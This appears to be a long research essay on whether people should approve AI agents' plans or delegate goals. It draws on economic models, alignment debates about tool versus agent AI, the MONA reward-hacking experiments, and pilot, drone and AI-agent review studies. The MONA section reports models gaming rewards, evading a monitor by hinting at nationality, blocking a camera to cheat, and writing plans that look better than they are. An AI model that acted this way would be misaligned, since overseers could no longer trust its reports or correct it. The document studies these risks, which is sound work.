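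Suppose an agent can always hide a software fault with a quick patch, which is worth $100 to the company. Sometimes it can also make a proper repair worth $500, but it prefers the patch. If the company permits both, it gets $100 every time. If it forbids the patch, it gets $500 when a repair is possible and nothing otherwise. Forbidding the patch is therefore better on average if repairs are possible more than 20% of the time. But a reviewer who considers each patch separately would approve every one, because a patch is better than nothing.

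Under some regularity conditions, the principal should permit a larger share of projects when they care more about the agent's payoff, and a smaller share when the agent has access to more projects. The second result suggests that giving an AI agent new tools is a reason to review its limits, because the agent may choose some of the new options over better old ones. Armstrong and Vickers also consider an agent who must work to find projects. In that case, the principal may permit a few mildly harmful projects to keep the agent searching, which is a version of Aghion and Tirole's argument about initiative.

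### An illustration: when a review pays for itself

None of these models puts a price on a single review, but a short calculation can. Let p be the chance that a plan contains a harmful flaw that is visible in the plan, and d the chance that the reviewer catches it. Let e, which no longer stands for effort, be the chance of harm that arises only in execution. L is the loss if either kind of harm occurs, and c is the cost of the review and the delay. For small probabilities, the expected costs are:

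> Delegation: (p + e)L
>
> Approval: (p(1 − d) + e)L + c

Subtracting one from the other shows that approval is worthwhile when pdL is greater than c. Suppose p is 5%, L is $2,000, c is $25 and e is 2%. Experiments with reviewers can measure d. The table uses one fairly good value of d and one poor one.

| | Flaws in the plan | Harm in execution | Review and delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | $100 | $40 | $0 | $140 |
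| Approval, d = 40% | $60 | $40 | $25 | $125 |
| Approval, d = 14% | $86 | $40 | $25 | $151 |

The better reviewer prevents $40 of expected loss for $25, a net gain of $15. The poorer one prevents only $14, so the company would save $11 by skipping the review. The two arrangements cost the same when d is 25%. With d at 14%, the review would pay only if the potential loss were above about $3,570.

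Review never reduces e. The $40 would remain even if the reviewer caught every flaw in every plan. Reducing it requires a control that acts during the work, such as a blocked command or a check just before each deletion. Approval can even increase e if it ties the agent to an outdated plan. An increase of three-quarters of a percentage point would cost $15, the whole gain from the better reviewer.

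A more detailed plan can move some of the risk from e to p. In the customer database, listing the names did this for the mistaken 24-week query. If one percentage point of risk moves from e to p and d stays at 40%, approval costs $117 instead of $125. But the extra reading raises c and may lower d.

The calculation also shows why even diligent reviewers might stop reading closely. Raising d from 14% to 40% is worth $26 when p is 5%, but only $5.20 when p is 1%. At 1%, even a perfect reviewer would prevent just $20 of expected loss, less than the review costs. So as agents make fewer planning mistakes, careful review of ordinary plans gets harder to justify unless the possible loss also grows, which may well happen if companies respond by giving agents bigger jobs.

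The formula favours approval by assuming that a caught flaw costs nothing more to fix and that the reviewer never rejects a sound plan. If the reviewer rejected 5% of sound plans, at $100 each in lost time, that would add almost $5 to the cost of approval. The formula also covers only a single approval at the start, not how often the agent should stop for confirmation during a long job.

### How far the models apply to AI agents

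Aghion and Tirole's case for delegation is weaker for a language model than for an employee, because it depends on an agent who puts in less effort when it expects to be overruled. A language model has no obvious reason to do that. How hard it investigates depends mostly on its training, its instructions and the computing budget that the harness allows. If the agent's effort is fixed, delegating no longer increases initiative in their model, and keeping the right to overrule can only help, by Ee(1 − α)B. The remaining reasons to delegate are to save the reviewer's time and avoid delay.

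Training may reintroduce incentives. If a developer rewards a model when reviewers accept its plans, the model could learn to write plans that get accepted, much as the agent with the servers learns to ask for 80. Without such training, there is less reason to expect a veto to make an AI agent's proposals worse. There is also less reason to expect the deterrence that Marino describes, since an agent that doesn't anticipate rejection has no reason to hold back a poor plan.

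Dessein's result requires both sides to know how their interests conflict. The manager in the server example can use a request only because they know that the agent wants exactly ten servers too many. Someone who reviews an AI agent's plan rarely knows whether the agent tends to delete too many accounts or too few, and the error may have no consistent direction. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that when the conflict depends on something only the agent can see, advice may become more informative, and either advice or delegation can work better.

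Their laboratory experiment tests a case like that. In each round, a "worker" knew which of three projects suited the situation, and a "manager" did not. The two players' interests agreed in 75%, 60% or 40% of rounds, depending on the group, and were opposed in the rest. The 466 participants played for money. Workers mostly reported honestly when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they misled the manager in 88% to 98% of cases and otherwise admitted the conflict or declined to advise. Managers in the 60% group still earned more with advice than by delegating, and the difference was not significant in the other two groups. Given the choice, managers kept the decision in 63% to 71% of rounds.

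This seems a better model of an AI agent than a constant bias, because the agent's aims usually match the user's but occasionally do not. It is also dangerous, because the proposals that most needed scrutiny looked just like the honest ones. When managers had to delegate, they allowed an average of 2.6 of the three projects in the 75% group and 1.7 in the 40% group, so they tightened the limits as trust fell.

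The economic models also assume that the agent has stable preferences. A language model can draft different plans for the same request, and text it reads halfway through a job can change what it tries to do. An estimate of α from last month's work may therefore be a poor guide to the next task. This problem affects Armstrong and Vickers's approach least, since a company can enforce a limit without knowing what the agent wants. Setting the limit well still requires some idea of which options the agent tends to choose.

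Finally, the models assume that an approved project goes ahead as described, but an AI agent may not follow the approved plan. Suppose the reviewer corrects a flaw in the plan, but the agent follows such corrections only some of the time and otherwise does what it first proposed. The expected saving from review then shrinks in proportion to the share of corrections the agent follows. In the $2,000 example with d at 40%, the review costs more than its expected saving if the agent follows fewer than 62.5% of the corrections.

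## Arguments from AI alignment about machines that only propose

Economic models of who should decide usually take the agent's preferences as given. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, start from a harder case, in which the planner may be much more capable than the reviewer and nobody may know what training has led the planner to pursue. One suggestion is to build machines that only propose plans and to leave every action to people.

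The best-known version of the argument dates from 2012, when the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky complained that the Institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both use the data they have to calculate which action would best serve some aim. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely intermediate results and other options that score well. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one, and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

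*Tools versus agents* uses a request to prevent human suffering to illustrate the appeal of an AI that only proposes plans. The AI comes up with two: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever scored higher, but a person who read both would choose the cure.

The argument relies on four premises: that software can separate planning from acting, that a system which only displays plans has no reason to mislead, that a person can tell a good plan from a bad one, and that people will keep using tools when agents are available.

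### Can software separate planning from acting?

Karnofsky points out that a programmer can replace the instruction to execute an action with one to display it, and that most software already works this way. Terraform and the plan modes of coding agents show that planning an action can be separated from executing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied that it removes less of the danger than it seems to. A planner can't score every possible action (even Google Maps doesn't check every route), so it has to search, and the search determines which plans people see. In Yudkowsky's example, computer scientists needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on human plans in many fields would have to do that kind of research itself. It would need to predict consequences,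 invent methods and write its own code, and much the same abilities make a powerful agent dangerous.

A planner also needs information, and collecting it is itself an action. Karnofsky suggests that the tool treat its data as fixed, apart from a few safe ways of collecting more, and otherwise recommend what to collect and why. People could then drop particular reviews once experience showed they were unnecessary. A plan mode that lets an agent read files but not edit them is a similar compromise.

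### Does a tool have a reason to mislead?

Karnofsky argues that a tool may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he sees no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately. He calls it a category error to say that such a program wants something, because neither calculating a plan nor displaying it involves an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

Yudkowsky objects that a program that displays its plans to a user needs some criterion for choosing one explanation over another. If the criterion is how accurate the user's beliefs become, the program can score well with a self-fulfilling prediction. For example, it might tell a patient that death is certain, and the patient might then give up on treatment. If the criterion is how good the outcome is, the program might score better with a useful falsehood than with the truth.

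This argument barely applies to Google Maps, which draws every route in the same way. It applies more to a language model, which generates the wording of its plan and whose developers may have trained it on people's reactions to its answers.

*Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of all the user's resources, including the AI itself, so even an honest tool may recommend that the user put it to work as an agent. A person who approved that plan would be delegating the goal.

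### Can a person judge the plan?

Karnofsky expected a tool to show people its reasoning transparently, but Yudkowsky doubted that they could follow it. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted.

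Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a more ordinary problem, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. A tool's summary of its suggestion can leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present the suggestion in the most attractive light. Branwen adds that users will check less as they come to trust the tool. Such a reviewer has formal authority but little real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

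How serious this is depends on the job. A manager can check a list of 412 customer accounts before approving their deletion, and a cautious one can run the deletion on a copy of the database first. A plan to replace a bank's payment system is closer to the DNA sequence, because a short description can't convey most of what might go wrong.

### Will people keep using tools?

Branwen argues mainly that competition favours systems that act, and applies Amdahl's law to show why. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. If the person takes half the time, the process can become at most twice as fast, however fast the AI becomes.

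The pressure to remove the person is much stronger with some forms of approval than with others. Suppose an agent needs four minutes to delete 412 accounts, and a person spends 69 minutes approving the deletions one by one. Removing the person would make the job about 18 times faster. If the person instead spent five minutes reviewing a plan, removing them would make the job only a little over twice as fast.

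Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to gather, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so it should perform at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when to decline. This argument is about capability, and an agent that plans better may still be less safe.

Karnofsky had considered the possibility of a race. He replied that anyone who released a powerful agent to get ahead would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would probably ignore the Institute's safety theories too. The remedy, in his view, would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer to the Institute, but it gives no reason to expect people to keep using tools instead of agents.

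Branwen has turned out to be mostly right on this point, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they do so because agents make business sense and users want them. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the shift to agents, which may be why engineers still approve Terraform plans.

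Karnofsky had once guessed that the tool–agent distinction explained why so few experts were worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he no longer thought experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, though that isn't quite a retraction of the case for tools.

### Agents that predict approval

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to keep human judgement in control without requiring a person to approve each action. An "approval-directed" agent, Arthur, estimates how highly an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

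Arthur doesn't stop to ask, so this is not plan approval. It also differs from goal delegation, because Arthur takes only actions that it expects Hugh to endorse, while a goal-directed agent takes whatever action it expects to produce the result, including one Hugh would have refused. Hugh's predicted opinion after hours of thought might even be a better guide than his actual approval after ten seconds, although the only basis for it is Arthur's prediction.

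Christiano expected this design's failures to be mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. However, Arthur can't use an idea Hugh wouldn't recognise as good. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best.

One of Christiano's examples shows why the ratings need care. Arthur must decide whether to cross a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, because it wastes only a little time, the detour's expected rating is just above 0.995, and Arthur takes it.

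Yudkowsky was less optimistic. In a comment on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that a system which predicts human approval will generalise about it. The system might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and end up killing its users. Arthur's safety therefore depends on how accurate its predictions are in situations where Hugh has never given a rating.

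### Separate systems for proposing, judging and executing

In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed an "open agency", which divides the work among several systems. A person gives the goal to various generative models, which write different plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help people select one. Task-specific agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. Independent monitors report on the results so that people can revise the plan.

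This addresses several of the objections to tool AI. A reviewer who sees only one plan can't tell what the planner left out, but a rival plan or a critic might reveal it. Plans also have to be explicit enough for other components to execute, though Drexler concedes that people may still not understand them. He thinks the approach suits jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, but accepts that a single agent may be better for driving a car.

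Drexler assigns components different roles but doesn't limit their ability, so any of them could be a very powerful model. If the planner is capable enough to be dangerous, the other components have to notice when its plans are harmful. Critics built from the same model as the planner, or trained on the same data, may well have the same blind spots. Drexler also suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. That seems sensible, but it rewards good explanations, and a bad plan can be explained well.

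### MONA: approval as a training reward

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a form of approval into training. The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for behaviour its designers don't want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up a cheat that earns reward later.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the agent takes action a in situation s, the two methods train it to maximise different quantities:

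> Ordinary training: r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards
>
> MONA: rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here r and rᴵ are the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must estimate this without observing what the action leads to, so an action that sets up a later cheat gets no reward from the cheat. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the cheat, as long as the action that sets it up doesn't look valuable in itself.

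Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge rewarded valid, correct tests but didn't reward covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

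In the second environment, the model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the experimenters swapped the nationality labels, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as was possible without knowing the nationality.

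The third was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the released data for a neural-network version. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. After training with MONA, there was no cheating, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

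In another loan experiment, cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. A fixed copy of the model used the rewritten application to make the loan decision, and the score of that decision determined the approval the rewrite received. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy, even though MONA's short-sighted rule still applied.

A drawback of MONA is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn it. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking still did limited harm, and presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

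Heath also replaced the perfect overseer of the grid experiment with a learned one, which is closer to what a developer would have. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't conclude from this result whether MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

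MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend that a step be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Someone who approves a whole plan at once treats it as one large step. By the same reasoning, a plan should be short enough, or split into small enough stages, for the reviewer to judge each part.

### Plans written to win approval

A reviewer sees a plan's description but not its consequences. Training or selection that favours plans reviewers accept therefore favours both good plans and plans that look better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to set up later rewards, but acknowledge that it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action.

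Suppose a planner could write 1,000 plans for a job. Ten of them contain a harmful shortcut that the reviewer won't notice and that makes the plan look quicker and simpler. A planner that picks at random will offer one of these ten 1% of the time. A planner that picks whatever the reviewer will rate highest may offer one every time, even if it has no intention to deceive.

Training a planner on its reviewer's decisions can reduce the value of later reviews. In the earlier $2,000 example, 5% of plans had a visible flaw, the reviewer caught 40% of those flaws, and approval cost $125 against $140 for delegation. Suppose a developer trains the planner until its plans no longer contain flaws the reviewer would catch. If those flaws simply disappear, 3% of plans still have a flaw and the 2% risk of harm in execution remains. Delegation then costs $100 (5% of $2,000), and approval costs $125, because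 the $25 review no longer catches anything. If the planner replaces them with flaws the reviewer misses, delegation costs $140 and approval $165. Past reviews helped only in the first case, but in both cases the company would save $25 by dropping the review. A test with ordinary planted errors wouldn't reveal this, because the reviewer would still catch 40% of them.

The evidence that this happens to plans is indirect. Chatbots trained on human ratings can learn to agree with users instead of telling them the truth, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix this because it happens in a single step. They also warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make single-step cheating more likely, and most written plans contain some explanation of this kind. Heath cites research on learned reward models in which true performance rose early in training,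 then fell as the system exploited the reward model's errors. But software gave the approval in all three MONA environments, so those experiments don't show how easily a planner would learn to mislead a person.

One reply is to change how the reviewer forms a judgement. Farquhar and colleagues list several methods, roughly from most to least safe, and each requires something different of the reviewer.

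| How the reviewer judges a step | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Ask whether it would help them finish the task their own way | Do the whole task themselves |
| Estimate its usefulness if the agent continues | Recognise a useful step, even if they couldn't have thought of it |
| Rely on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Make sure the forecaster reports unwanted behaviour as well as likely success |
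| Finish the task themselves in a simulator and score the result | Avoid being steered into completing the cheat |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that estimating usefulness will often be the right choice, because evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one. This is plausible for the customer database, but less plausible when the planner knows things the reviewer doesn't.

In reply, Christiano proposes using AI assistance to strengthen the overseer along with the agent, so that the overseer stays ahead of whatever process generates the proposals. This assumes that the overseer can find out what the agent knows. The AI critics Drexler proposes could also help, if they make different mistakes from the reviewer and the developer doesn't reward them for agreeing with the planner.

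A developer could also keep reviewers' decisions out of training, which would require nothing of reviewers. But some sources of selection would remain. Customers may prefer the product whose plans they find most convincing, and a company may keep adjusting its instructions to the agent until reviewers stop complaining.

The hardest disagreement is about whether to show reviewers how plans turned out. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to show raters the simulated outcome of an AI's advice before they score it, which makes it harder for bad advice to score well just by sounding right. But once approval depends on outcomes, an agent can learn to manipulate them, as the loan experiment shows. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer that reviewers judge plans in advance, with other methods to help them spot single-step tricks. A company can still compare approved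 plans with their results to train its reviewers or tighten the agent's limits, as long as the developer doesn't turn those results into the agent's reward.

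## Experiments with pilots and drone operators

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were testing how well people judge a machine's proposals long before anyone reviewed a language model's plan. They distinguish *management by consent*, in which the machine waits for a person to approve its proposal, from *management by exception*, in which it goes ahead unless a person stops it. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, place these at levels 5 and 6, respectively, of a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the computer's suggestion.

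Plan approval and action approval are both forms of management by consent. An AI agent that posted its plan and started work ten minutes later unless someone objected would be operating under management by exception.

### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions about route, height and speed. Each descent contained a different conflict, and a pilot who fully understood the proposal would have refused or corrected it.

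The conflicts were of the two types that Olson and Sarter (1999) define in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break another rule that applies to the flight, or tell the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the automation carries out the clearance badly, by doing more or less than the pilot expects or by doing it in an unexpected way.

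The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001) gives an example of automation doing too much. When a 757 pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if the controller only moves the aircraft to a parallel runway, the limits still apply. Pilots who don't expect the deletion often don't check for it, and the aircraft then misses an altitude the controller assigned.

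The same mistake could happen with the customer database. Some databases are set up so that deleting an account also deletes its orders and invoices. The plan's fourth step, "Delete the selected accounts from the customer table", would read the same whether or not the database was set up this way. A manager who compared the plan with the request would find everything they had asked for, and nothing would prompt them to look further. Terraform deals with this by listing every managed resource it will delete, including those the engineer never mentioned.

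Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to the system's poor feedback and to pilots' trouble predicting what it would do. The two are related because pilots of highly automated aircraft tend not to scan all their instruments. According to Olson, they check particular ones to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so they can easily miss an unexpected extra action.

Even among pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed, nearly a quarter missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In the earlier calculation, d is the chance that a reviewer catches a visible flaw. For these pilots, it was only a little above 75%.

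Pilots whose system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were also less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude, presumably because entering a number by hand makes a pilot read it. When the aircraft then climbed, they reacted late or wrongly, for instance by looking for a fault in the autopilot.

The experiment also compared text with graphic displays. Olson recommends graphics when a pilot has to combine several values, as in judging a descent path, and says automation should show both what it is doing and why.

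Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation that appears to cover the same experiment, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were both associated with poorer detection. Pilots would understandably question a trusted controller's instructions less, but the link between distrust of the automation and poorer detection is harder to explain. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system use it less and so are worse at predicting what it will do. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of a machine may not make them better at finding its mistakes.

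Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current aircraft type were less likely to notice the automation's errors than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but hadn't yet seen enough on the job to make up for it.

Olson's review also mentions a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy that is closer to plan approval. Pilots in the study used an aid that suggested flight plans, and they often followed risky suggestions when the aid had not accounted for where bad weather was heading. Olson reports that the second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have much the same picture of the situation. A second manager who reads only the same five-step plan may catch few additional errors for the same reason.

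### Consent and exception with several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared consent, exception and manual control when one person supervised one, two or four simulated drones. McCarley and Wickens describe the task in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. The drones flew preprogrammed routes, and the operator had to find three enemy targets and one friendly one, avoid enemy fire, and deal with events as they came up. In the consent and exception conditions, the operator had help with these events from a decision aid that was right either 100% or 95% of the time.

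Consent gave the best mission efficiency, which Ruff and colleagues defined as enemy targets destroyed per missile fired. Exception did about as well as manual control. Operators were more likely to notice the aid's false alarms under consent than under exception. They also rated their own understanding of the situation highest under consent, and especially low under exception with the 95% aid.

This is fairly good evidence that having to give approval makes people check more. But the efficiency measure shows little about throughput because it doesn't include time, so an operator who thought for a minute before each shot could score very well.

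On one workload scale, manual control was the most demanding, and consent was more demanding than exception when the aid was imperfect. On another scale, workload rose with the number of drones under both manual control and consent. Trust in the automation fell as the number of drones increased.

Two follow-up experiments by Ruff and colleagues in 2004, which McCarley and Wickens also summarise, did not reproduce the advantage of consent. In the first, operators supervised two or four drones, approving new routes and marking targets in images. Under exception, they had 15 seconds to override a route change and 40 seconds for a decision about an image. Results did not differ consistently between consent and exception. One likely reason is that operators under exception often carried out the recommendation themselves before the time ran out, which made the arrangement much like consent. They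 did this more often with two drones than with four.

The second experiment used four drones and varied the time limits, to as little as 10 seconds for routes and 15 for images. Under management by exception, shorter limits raised workload and worsened performance on both tasks, and the automation more often acted before the operator did. Under management by consent, ratings stayed about the same whatever the limit. So management by exception gives real oversight only if the operator has enough time to read and think. Fifteen seconds may be enough for a change of route on a map, but it would be too short for a two-page plan.

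Cummings and Mitchell's result seems to contradict Ruff's first experiment. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones that had to hit targets on a schedule. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. One level gave them a table of times, and another gave them a coloured timeline. A third, the "active" aid, also warned of periods when the operator would have too much to do and recommended changes, such as moving a deadline. At the most automated level, the computer armed and fired weapons itself after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to object.

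The level of automation made no significant difference when there were few unexpected events. When there were many, the group with the active aid did worse than the other three. Its members kept asking to move deadlines, which added to their work. They also trusted predictions of bottlenecks 15 minutes ahead as much as predictions for the next five minutes, although the more distant ones were much less reliable.

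Cummings and Mitchell describe the active aid as the closest match to management by consent, but the match is loose because the aid only made recommendations, and the operator then had to request the change. Its fixes were also local, so accepting one could create a new conflict later in the schedule. The result is stronger evidence that proposals can distract operators than that management by consent works badly. Long plans may distract in a similar way, since a list of 20 steps gives the first and the twentieth the same prominence, though the twentieth depends on everything that happens before it.

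They also report signs of overreliance (accepting a machine's output when it is wrong) under exception, where operators destroyed more wrong targets than people with the timeline or the active aid. That evidence is weak because there were only eight such errors in the whole experiment, people with the simple table also made more of them, and the differences between levels weren't statistically significant. Their advice to be wary of exception when a mistake could release a weapon is still sensible, because a single error could do so much harm.

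### Delegation by plays

In the drone experiments, researchers fixed the arrangement in advance, but in other research the operator chooses how much to delegate each time. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach can call a play by name because the players have already learned it. The players still decide how to carry it out, within its limits. In a system for drones, the operator might call "search this area" and leave the rest to the software, or also specify which drones to use, which route to take, or which region to avoid.

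For this to work, the operator and the software need a shared breakdown of each task into smaller tasks. The operator can then give instructions at any level, and the software fills in whatever the operator left open. A company could write a play called "retire inactive accounts" that always exports a backup and skips accounts with unpaid invoices. A manager in a hurry would run it with the standard 24-month cut-off, while a more careful one would change the cut-off, ask for the list of names and exclude the large client.

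A play combines plan approval with bounded delegation. The company can review the play's fixed parts once, thoroughly and without time pressure, so each later approval concerns only a few choices. The manager also knows what a normal run looks like, which should make an unusual one easier to spot. This addresses the pilots' difficulty in predicting the automation.

Researchers tested a simple version in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team. Being able to call plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent's behaviour was unpredictable. Players did best when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand, though this slightly increased their workload. In a further experiment, players did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when they had four robots, but the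 advantage disappeared with eight. Choosing how much to delegate takes effort, and a person supervising eight robots may have no attention left for it.

These experiments tested whether plays help people get more done, not whether they help catch bad proposals. Plays also require someone to work out the task beforehand, which is realistic for deleting old accounts every quarter but much less so for finding an unfamiliar bug.

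### How far the results apply to AI agents

The pilots in the cockpit study missed many of the conflicts, even though they were professionals reviewing short proposals about a task they knew well. An AI agent's plan may run to several pages of prose about a job the reviewer has never done, which leaves more room for unwanted extras. The flight computer was also consistent, so a pilot could in principle learn what it did after a runway change. A language model may write a different plan each time it gets the same request, so its reviewers will probably learn less from practice about what to expect.

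A pilot in a descent has to answer quickly, whereas a manager reviewing an AI agent's plan can leave it until the next morning or query the database first. This advantage shrinks when one person supervises several agents that finish planning at about the same time. In another drone experiment that McCarley and Wickens describe, people took longer to check and approve new routes with five drones than with three.

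AI agents can also ask questions, which the flight computers in these studies could not. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, had clearance to fly to a point named Rozo but entered "R". The computer interpreted this as a beacon near Bogotá, roughly 100 miles in the wrong direction, and turned the aircraft almost all the way round while it was descending among mountains, where it crashed. Olson points out that the computer could not recognise that the instruction was ambiguous. A language model might well have asked whether the crew meant to turn away from the airport. But an agent can only ask about an ambiguity it recognises, and one that takes "inactive" to mean "no recent login" may not notice that the word could mean something else.

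The finding about automation that does too much probably carries over best, because it is more about how people check things than about aircraft. A reviewer who starts from their own request will look for what they asked for. A plan could help by separately listing everything the job would change that the reviewer didn't mention, such as the orders and invoices attached to each account. The agent can list only the side effects it knows about, so for a large deletion it would be safer to run the job on a copy and show the manager which tables changed.

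Reviewers also need an easy way to correct a plan. In a survey Olson and Sarter published in 1998, more than three-quarters of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and few involved taking manual control. The researcher who raised the laboratory agent's injection budget outside the approval step had a similar problem. If the only convenient answers are "accept" and "reject", a manager who wants to change one line of an otherwise good plan may accept it as it is.

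## Experiments with people reviewing AI agents

More recent experiments put people in charge of language-model agents instead of aircraft and drones. Most participants were crowdworkers or volunteers doing tasks that researchers had set, but these experiments resemble the choice between approving a plan and delegating a goal much more closely than the earlier ones did.

### Editing a plan or checking each action

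In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and booking a flight, in a simulation that involved no real money. About half could edit the agent's plan before it started, and the rest had to accept the plan as written. Separately, about half could correct each action as the agent proposed it, and the rest let the agent run.

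The four combinations roughly match goal delegation, plan approval, action approval, and approval of both the plan and the actions. The match with goal delegation is loose because those participants saw the plan, though they couldn't change it. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

| Job | Neither | Edit the plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
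| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed plan) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight booking (sound plan) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages aren't statistically significant. The individual jobs are more informative, because editing the plan and checking the actions fixed different problems.

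For the currency job, the user wanted two exchanges, and the agent's plan put both into one step. The software turned each main step into exactly one action, so one exchange never happened. Participants who could edit the plan could have split the step with a button, but few of them ended up with a correct result. Those who could only check actions could not add the missing one, and all of them failed. The flaw is a little artificial, since two exchanges in one step would look fine to anyone who had forgotten the one-action rule from the tutorial.

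The alarm plan was initially correct, but some people's edits made it worse. When no one checked the agent's actions, letting people edit the plan lowered accuracy from 95% to 75%. Accuracy was 94% among people whose edits hadn't made the plan worse, so the bad edits explain nearly all of the drop.

On the trip to Japan, the plan was also right, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which editing the plan couldn't prevent. This is the risk called e in the earlier cost calculation, the harm that arises only in execution. Checking the actions raised accuracy from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of the people who could correct the agent still ended up with the wrong result.

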